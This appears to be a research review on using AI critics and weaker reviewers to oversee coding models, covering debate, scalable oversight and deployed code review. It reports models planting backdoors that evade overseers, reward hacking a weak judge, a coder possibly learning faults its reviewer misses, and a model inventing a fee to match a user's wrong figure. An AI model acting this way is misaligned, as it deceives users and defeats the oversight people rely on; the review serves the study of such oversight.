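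Outside reviewers can make mistakes when they don't know something the coder knows. Song searched the 1,995 unmatched complaints for keywords and attributed 187 to gaps or biases in the reviewer's knowledge. In 136 of these, the reviewer said a feature or tool did not exist. A coder that believed such a complaint about a real feature would remove working code.

Two different reviewers can find more errors than one reviewer used twice. Across all 30 texts, one review from Claude and one from GPT-5.4 found 56.7% of the planted errors, while two reviews from Claude found 42.7%. The mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews from GPT-5.4, so the benefit may come from adding a better reviewer rather than from combining different ones.

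### A stern tone changes more answers

The wording of a critique can also affect how many correct answers it breaks. In *RAudit*, Chang and Geng (2026) gave five older models the same criticism with either a polite or a stern introduction. The questions asked whether a claim about cause and effect followed from the evidence, so this experiment also tested reasoning rather than code repair.

| Tone | Correct answers that became wrong | Wrong answers that became correct | Net gain |
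|---|---|---|---|
| Polite | 100 of 518 (19%) | 154 of 612 (25%) | 54 |
| Stern | 149 of 518 (29%) | 188 of 612 (31%) | 39 |

Stern criticism led the models to break 49 more answers and repair 34 more than polite criticism did. By the break-even rule, polite criticism would help a model that started below about 57% accuracy, while stern criticism would help only below about 52%. The models started at 46%, so both tones helped on balance. The increase in changed answers is much clearer than the difference in net gain, which is only 15 answers out of 1,130. The result agrees with Zhang's finding that more forceful requests for a revision did more harm than good.

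A stern tone made GPT-3.5 give up 14.8 percentage points more of its correct answers without helping it correct any more of its wrong ones, but GPT-4o responded almost identically to both tones.

The results also depended on which model judged the answers. Chang and Geng used GPT-4o as the judge in this comparison. When GPT-5.2 judged the models' responses to critiques instead, the net effect of criticism changed from positive to negative for three of the five models.

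In another experiment, the stern tone worked better. The models solved school arithmetic problems in which the user had suggested a wrong answer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 95.4% before any critique, 94.4% after a polite one and 98.0% after a stern one. Chang and Geng argue that firmness helps when a problem has a clear answer and the model needs a reason to disregard the user.

However, the published examples from the arithmetic experiment differ in more than tone. One polite critique approved Claude's correct calculation, then asked whether the user's figure meant Claude had missed a fee. Claude invented a fee to reach that figure. The stern critiques pointed to contradictions between the model's working and its answer. Code reviewers might likewise do better to point out a specific contradiction than to change their tone, but this experiment did not test that.

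### Checking the complaint before changing the code

One way to reduce wrongful rejections of correct code is to test the reviewer's proposed fix. Jin and Chen built a filter that runs both the original program and the fix. If the original passes the tests and the fix fails, or if both pass and behave the same, the filter overrules the rejection. On HumanEval, this cut the average share of correct programs rejected from 54.8% to 16.3%, but the models also accepted slightly more faulty programs.

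The filter used the benchmark's own tests and extra tests that GPT-4o wrote. A team with tests that good would have much less need for a reviewer's verdict. The result shows that running the code can expose many false complaints, but it doesn't show how well the filter would work with only a few weak tests.

A second model call can also check the complaints. In *Adversarial Review* (Qiu and Gill, 2026), a reviewer comments on a program, and a critic then checks whether each complaint is real and whether the reviewer missed anything. The coder may edit the program only after the reviewer and critic agree, and the new version goes through the same process. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played all three roles.

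The coder passed 77% of 105 LiveCodeBench problems without review, and the same share after reviewing its own program or with one separate reviewer. It passed 75% with two reviewers and 87% with the reviewer and critic together. The critic may not explain the whole gain, because this method also allowed several rounds of editing, while the setups with one or two reviewers made a single edit.

The two models sometimes agreed and were wrong. When Qiu and Gill compared the method's comments with those of human reviewers on 100 pull requests, the method did worse than a single reviewer. In one case, the critic accepted the reviewer's vague concerns and added another of its own. In another, it raised a real bug but dropped it when the reviewer confidently disagreed without citing any code.

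The researchers then required each side to support its objections with specific code. The score, which combines precision and recall, rose from 0.457 to 0.533. A single reviewer scored 0.495. The researchers had designed these rules after studying failures on the same benchmark, so the improvement might be smaller on other pull requests.

On the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, the review method raised the success rate from 71.6% to 75.2% and used about 4.5 times as many tokens. It also broke at least one fix that would have worked. In that case, the agent had to add an option for extra header rows to a table writer in Astropy, an astronomy library. Without review, it wrote a 24-line patch that passed.

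With review, the reviewer asked, "what if the user calls read() separately?" The critic did not object that this was outside the task. The agent added a new method for reading tables and removed an existing setting, and the patch failed the hidden tests. This is the "added requirement" error that Jin and Chen describe, and a rule that requires only evidence in the code might not catch it. The critic would also have to check whether anyone had asked for the change.

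## Can a weaker reviewer oversee a stronger coder?

In most of the repair experiments, the most useful feedback came from people, stronger models or critics that had seen the answer. The strongest coders may have no such critic. A critic more capable than the best coder would be as hard to trust as the coder itself. A weaker critic may miss the fault. It may also break working code, as GPT-5.5 did when it reviewed Claude's programs.

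Research on scalable oversight offers a possible solution. Confirming that a bug exists is usually easier than finding it, so a weaker reviewer might still be effective if a stronger model pointed out specific faults for it to check.

### Critiques that help people find faults

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, tested this idea on summaries of stories and articles. They trained OpenAI models to write critiques and showed people up to eight per summary. With this help, people reported about 50% more faults.

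Some of those extra faults might not have been real, so the researchers also had people write summaries with a deliberate, well-hidden flaw. Readers found the intended flaw 27% of the time on their own and 45% of the time with the model's critiques. The summary writers judged about the same share of the comments valid in both conditions (73% and 71%).

As models got larger, their summaries became harder to criticise, but their ability to criticise their own summaries improved faster. However, a model may detect a poor answer without being able to explain what is wrong with it. To measure this gap, Saunders and colleagues had a model write two answers, then chose between them in two ways, using either the model's own estimate of whether each answer was flawed or the severity of its critiques, as judged by people. If the model's estimates lead to better choices, the model has information that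 its critiques leave out.

The estimates led to better choices for summaries and logic puzzles, but not for addition or reading comprehension. For summaries, the gap was about the same in small and large models. This matters for oversight because a reviewer can check an explanation but has to trust a verdict that comes without one. The gap may overstate what the models understood, since they could have relied on irrelevant clues, such as a careless author's writing style.

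Any test of oversight also needs a way to check whether the weaker reviewer was right. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022) proposes sandwiching, in which non-experts supervise a model on a task they cannot do reliably alone, and experts provide the standard for judging the result. In its first experiment, people who simply questioned a model in conversation gave good but imperfect answers to two sets of hard questions. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) applies the same design to people with little programming experience who ask a model to build software. Most studies of code use hidden tests instead of experts.

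### Debate over a program

In debate, two equally capable models argue for opposing answers, and a person or a weaker model decides between them. Each debater has a reason to expose the other's errors, which should give the judge specific claims to check.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester et al., 2026), debate helped people more consistently than it helped models. On questions about little-known technologies, people's accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after they read a debate. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4% in one setting, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance. The models had far less room to improve, so the results don't show that people are better judges of debates in general.

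Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested a form of debate on 976 competition programming problems. A strong model wrote a program and defended it. The same model, acting as a critic, agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker judge decided whether the program was correct. In the comparison condition, the judge heard only the defence.

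The table shows how much the critic changed the judge's macro-F1 score, which averages how well the judge identified correct programs and how well it identified wrong ones. A judge that approved everything would therefore score badly. The last two columns show how often judges who reached the right verdict had worked through the problem themselves.

| Coder and critic | Judge | Change in score | Judge checked, no critic | Judge checked, with critic |
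|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +7.3 to +14.0 points | 94–99% | 97–98% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 (not significant) | 67–82% | 16–31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 (not significant) | 61–67% | 25–53% |

The critic helped only where it was better than the judge at telling correct programs from wrong ones and the judge also checked the critic's claims. The two judges that gained nothing often summarised the critic's opinion instead of checking it. Two pairs of models that debated logic puzzles fitted the same pattern and gained 14.0 and 15.7 points. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairs are too few to establish a rule.

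In the three successful pairs, the judges approved 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong answers and rejected about as many correct ones. Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's first statement rather than later rounds of argument, so one critique may be enough if the judge checks it.

### Scaling laws for oversight

Engels, Baek and colleagues studied how oversight changes as the gap between the two models grows in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025). They set up games between an overseer and a model trying to evade it, and gave each model an Elo score for each role. They compared these scores with the model's general ability, measured by a public ranking based on people's preferences. They expected skill at each game to stay flat below some minimum level of ability, rise steadily above it, and level off once a model had mastered the game.

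In the coding game, the evading model added a backdoor, a hidden fault that a particular input triggers. The altered program had to pass its original tests, fail on that input and get past the overseer's inspection. As general ability increased, models improved faster at planting backdoors than at detecting them. Stronger models succeeded more often because more of their backdoors worked, not because they were better at hiding the working ones.

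The researchers then calculated whether a chain of overseers could do better, with a trusted model checking a slightly stronger one, which then checks the next. Every step has to succeed, so for n steps with success rates p₁ to pₙ, the chance of overall success is

p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Each added step makes the gaps smaller but adds another chance of failure. For example, if three steps each succeeded 90% of the time, the chain would succeed about 73% of the time. With the best number of steps and a total gap of 400 Elo points, the estimated success rate was 51.7% for debate and 10.0% for the coding game. Both rates fell further for stronger systems.

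These estimates come from trend lines fitted to the game results. The 10.0% looks worse than the actual results, in which even the strongest models did not get backdoors past the weakest overseers significantly more than half the time. The coding game also involves deliberate sabotage of short programs, whereas most faults in a coding agent's work are probably accidental.

### Weak reviewers and the patches of coding agents

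The most direct evidence on honest mistakes comes from Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Groundability, Not Scale Alone*. They collected 411 traces, or records of a coding agent's work on a task, including the final patch, the steps taken and the output of any commands. The project's official tests determined whether each patch was acceptable.

| Agent and tasks | Traces | Acceptable patches | Defective patches | No code changed |
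|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, Python | 154 | 53 | 85 | 16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, Python | 59 | 15 | 34 | 10 |
| GPT-5.4, nine other languages | 78 | 38 | 0 | 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, Python | 120 | 23 | 0 | 97 |

Six reviewers, from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-4.1, could accept a patch, reject it or say they were uncertain. Each voted five times, and the majority decided. Guo and colleagues call these reviewers weak because they belong to earlier or smaller generations than GPT-5.4, not because of measured ability.

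Most of the defective patches left something out. In one task, the agent had to make the web framework Django reject any value other than true or false in a certain kind of database query. The agent added the check `self.rhs not in (True, False)` and a test. The patch looks right, but it still accepts the number 1 because Python treats 1 as equal to `True`.

When Llama saw only the changed code, it voted to accept this patch all five times. It also accepted all nine patches with omissions that the researchers used to design their method. GPT-4.1 caught only 27% of the defects in that design set. Giving reviewers the agent's full trace did not solve the problem, since a trace rarely shows what the agent failed to do.

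### Organised evidence raises suspicion of everything

Guo and colleagues next gave the reviewers structured evidence. A program organised the changed code, matched it to the task's requirements and listed possible omissions and risks, but nothing independently checked these points. For the Django patch, the evidence included a warning that the check could behave surprisingly with 0 and 1, and Llama now rejected the patch in all five votes. But with this kind of evidence, Llama also rejected about three-quarters of the acceptable GPT-5.4 patches.

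GPT-4.1 had the same problem. On the 32 traces in the design set, it caught 10 of 11 defects (91%) but rejected 18 of 21 acceptable patches (86%). The table shows results for the other 122 GPT-5.4 traces, which include 90 defects and 32 acceptable patches. The catch rate is the share of defects that the reviewer rejected.

| Reviewer | Catch rate, structured evidence | Over-rejection, structured evidence | Catch rate, official test results | Over-rejection, official test results |
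|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70% | 75% | 98% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 69% | 66% | 96% | 9% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 43% | 44% | 91% | 47% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 51% | 41% | 100% | 0% |
| Qwen3 235B | 28% | 19% | 90% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 69% | 62% | 100% | 0% |

With structured evidence, no reviewer's catch rate exceeded its over-rejection rate by more than 10 points. The reviewers differed mainly in how readily they rejected patches, not in how well they told good from bad.

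This also explains why size did not consistently predict quality. Llama caught far more defects than Qwen3, which has about 30 times as many parameters, but only because it rejected most patches, whether defective or acceptable. The larger models may have been slightly better at distinguishing the two, but 32 acceptable patches are too few to tell.

A correct diagnosis made a large difference in a more artificial test, in which the researchers removed one piece of logic from each of 15 correct patches. When the evidence identified the missing piece, Llama's catch rate rose from 7% to 100% and GPT-4.1's from 53% to 100%. The reviewers may have recognised faults they could not find themselves, but a reviewer that believed every reported omission would also have scored 100%, and the results with structured evidence suggest that these reviewers were often too credulous.

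### What the official tests prove

The last two columns of the table show the reviewers' results when their input also included whether the patch had passed the official tests. Five of the six reviewers improved on both measures, and GPT-OSS and GPT-4.1 classified all 122 traces correctly.

These perfect scores are weak evidence of an ability to review code, because the same tests define which patches are correct. A one-line rule that rejected every patch that failed the tests would also have scored 100%. Guo and colleagues therefore present this result as an upper bound on what a weak reviewer could do with a decisive check.

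The result does show that some reviewers cannot reliably use even a decisive check. Qwen2.5 72B still rejected 47% of the acceptable patches. In a follow-up, the researchers examined 198 of its false rejections and found that 173 contradicted the evidence it cited. Typically, it quoted a line showing that the tests had passed, then concluded that they had failed. Explicitly instructing it to treat the test results as decisive did not solve the problem.

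The traces in other languages and from Claude contained only correct patches and empty submissions. With structured evidence, Llama, GPT-OSS and GPT-4.1 accepted only 12, 5 and 7 of the 61 correct patches. With the official results, they accepted 49, 61 and 61. Llama was also surprisingly poor at rejecting empty submissions, which software can detect without a model. When given only the patch, it accepted 64 of 137 submissions that contained no code changes.

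### Checks that a team could actually run

A team reviewing a new patch has no official tests that settle whether it is right. Guo and colleagues built a procedure that does without them:

1. Reject the patch if it changes no code.
2. Reject it if a tool that analyses code without running it finds an error that the patch introduced.
3. Have Gemini 2.5 Pro write a test for the requested behaviour. Keep the test only if the original code fails it for the right reason, then accept the patch if it passes and reject it if it fails.
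4. If no usable test results, let Llama decide by five votes.

| | GPT-5.4 traces (121) | Gemini traces (59) |
|---|---|---|
| Traces decided | 89% | 86% |
| Errors among decided traces | 33% | 26% |
| Catch rate | 76% | 80% |
| Over-rejection | 66% | 67% |

The procedure rejected defective patches only slightly more often than acceptable ones. On the GPT-5.4 traces, the published rates imply that it accepted 19 patches, only 4 of them correct. About three-quarters of the traces were defective, so rejecting every patch would have had an error rate of 26%, lower than the procedure's 33%.

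The agents had only 12 turns per task, which probably contributed to their many failures. Over-rejection would do even more harm with a better coder. If 80 of every 100 patches were acceptable, a reviewer with the same rejection rates would reject about 53 good patches while catching 15 of the 20 bad ones.

Llama made 19 of the 21 false rejections on the GPT-5.4 traces. The generated tests were more useful, but mainly for finding faults. Rejecting a patch that failed its test was correct 82% of the time, but accepting one that passed was correct only 30% of the time, because one test covers only part of what a patch must do. Some tests were also too strict. In one case, the developers' own correct patch failed the generated test.

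The procedure doesn't purely measure weak oversight either, because Gemini 2.5 Pro is more capable than the Llama reviewer. In the second set of traces, Gemini also wrote the patches, so its tests could miss the same problems it missed when writing the code.

Another option is to let the reviewer investigate for itself. Guo and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 tools for reading, searching and running code on a sample of 60 traces. The model decided only about half of the traces, but it made fewer errors on those than the procedure did. It averaged less than one tool command per trace, so this was a weak test of what tools can add.

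### OpenAI's deployed reviewer

OpenAI has given its code reviewer much more extensive tools. Trębacz and colleagues describe how the reviewer, which the company trained as part of its Codex coding models, can search the whole project and run code, while early automated reviewers usually saw only the proposed change. When the researchers gave GPT-5 these tools, it caught more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms. Further training on code review improved it again.

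The reviewer favours precision over recall because developers stop using a tool that wastes their time. A comment is worth making if this quantity is positive:

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose that checking a comment takes 5 minutes and a false alarm wastes another 10. A comment about a bug that would cost an hour is worth making if it has more than a 21% chance of being right. If the bug would cost only 10 minutes, the chance has to exceed 75%. (These numbers are invented.)

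OpenAI uses a different balance when checking code during training. A training check can raise more false alarms because no developer has to read them, and it can use information about the task that a deployed reviewer would lack. Trębacz and colleagues warn that using one checker for both training and deployment could make it worse at both.

By October 2025, the reviewer was handling more than 100,000 pull requests a day from outside OpenAI and every one inside the company. Over 80% of reactions to its comments were positive, and developers changed their code in response to 52.7% of the comments. These figures show that developers find the reviewer useful, but not how many bugs it misses. They also depend on how well developers judge the comments. In a talk about the reviewer, Trębacz recalled dismissing a comment and realising only after an hour's investigation that it was right.

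The reviewer and the coder are the same underlying model, so the reviewer is the coder's equal rather than a weaker model. This creates a risk that the coder will learn to write faults the reviewer does not notice. OpenAI watches for this by comparing reviews of code written by Codex and by people. Authors acted on 46% of comments on pull requests written entirely by Codex and 53% of comments on those written by people, which Trębacz and colleagues take as a sign that the reviewer remains similarly effective. But the reviewer would not comment on faults it could not see, so those faults would not lower either percentage. The researchers acknowledge that they have no clean way to measure this risk directly.

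*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) states that no leading AI company has been documented using scalable oversight protocols in production, but Trębacz presents OpenAI's reviewer as scalable oversight in practice. The disagreement is probably about definitions, since OpenAI's reviewer helps people supervise a growing volume of code but does not use a protocol such as debate to let a weaker judge supervise a stronger model.

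### Does better repair show better oversight?

A weaker critic can sometimes help a stronger coder. Xie and colleagues cite CTRL's success with GPT-4o as evidence for scalable oversight, and Gandhi and colleagues found that small critics helped much larger agents fix more bugs. These results do not by themselves show that the critics could oversee the models they helped.

A weaker critic can improve a stronger coder without judging it accurately. The critic may prompt another attempt, stop an agent from repeating itself, or suggest an approach that works for reasons the critic has misunderstood. It is therefore safer to infer improvement from accurate judgment than the reverse. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a study of oversight, notes that if a weaker system can accurately judge a stronger one, its feedback could improve the stronger system.

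Repair experiments also rely on tests to identify which repairs succeeded. Even with the trained critics, every agent in Gandhi and colleagues' experiment left most of the bugs unfixed. Someone without the tests would have to work out which patches to trust, and the experiment did not measure whether the critics could help.

The critics also learned partly from sources that may not exist when people need oversight most. CTRL learned from test results, and the small critics learned from a much more capable model, Claude Opus 4.6, which Gandhi and colleagues also used as the judge. Neither method shows how to train a weak critic to review the strongest coder's work on tasks that nobody can check.

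Researchers always need correct answers to measure whether oversight works, but they can keep those answers out of the training and the review. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) did this with mathematics problems in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They trained a Gemini model on the verdicts of a weaker judge and used the correct answers only to measure the results.

Without a critic, the model learned to persuade the judge, and its rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell, a failure known as reward hacking. Training the model to critique its own solutions as well kept the judge reliable for much longer. Peak accuracy was 74.7% with the critic, 72.6% without it, and 77.3% when rewards were based on the correct answers. This is better evidence for oversight than a repair gain, because the judge didn't have the correct answers while the model was learning to exploit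 the judge's mistakes.

A critic trained to persuade a weaker judge will not necessarily learn to inform it. In early experiments with this method, the critic won almost every debate by writing at length, so the researchers limited it to 150 words.

An equivalent experiment for code would hide the tests from the coder, the critic and the reviewer, then use them afterwards to calculate catch and over-rejection rates. Guo and colleagues' procedure for real use comes close to this, and it barely separated good patches from bad ones. In Elasky and colleagues' experiments on code, debate clearly helped in one of three pairings.

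A good result would still not show whether the method works on properties that tests rarely cover, such as whether a design will be easy to maintain. Elasky and colleagues hypothesize that their results extend to tasks without automatic checks. Even Monperrus would still use people for changes that depend on requirements no agent has seen.

### Why the same critic can serve safety and capability

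After a critic finds a fault, a team can reject the program, have the coder repair it, or train the coder to avoid similar faults. Rejecting the program is a form of oversight, while repair and training also make the coder more capable. Ruan and colleagues found that practice at judging programs made a model better at writing them. Cao and He report that training a critic alongside a coder improved the coder's results with fewer training steps and fewer program runs. In Kenton and colleagues' experiment, the training that protected the judge also raised the model's accuracy in mathematics.

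This overlap matters to people who fund or choose safety research. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) uses the term "capabilities externalities" for gains in general ability that come from safety work. It recommends that safety researchers look for improvements that add little to general ability, because greater ability can make a system either safer or more dangerous.

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, argue that scalable oversight is especially prone to safetywashing, which they define as presenting gains in capability as progress in safety. In their view, people will need some way to supervise systems they do not fully understand, but companies will need the same kind of feedback to keep making those systems more capable.

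Their evidence is that scores on GPQA and QuALITY, two question sets common in oversight research, had correlations of 0.78 and 0.89 with models' general capabilities. A high score on either set is therefore not evidence of safety. The correlations are weaker evidence about oversight methods, because a sandwiching or debate experiment measures how much a weaker judge improves with help, not how well a model answers the questions alone.

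*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) accepts that scalable oversight can support the case that a system is safe, but warns that such oversight may increase risk if developers use it to build systems that people cannot reliably monitor. It also notes that nobody has verified whether the overseeing models reliably pursue the goals people intend.

If a company trains a coder to satisfy a critic, the faults the critic can detect should become rarer, while those it misses may remain. The code would improve on average, and people might check it less carefully, even though the remaining faults would be the hardest to find.

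To show a gain in safety, researchers would have to keep the coder unchanged and measure whether the critic helps a weaker reviewer reject more of the coder's faulty programs without rejecting more of the good ones. Elasky and colleagues measured something close to this. The main results for CTRL and for the small critics of Gandhi and colleagues are pass rates, which measure how much the coder improved with help.
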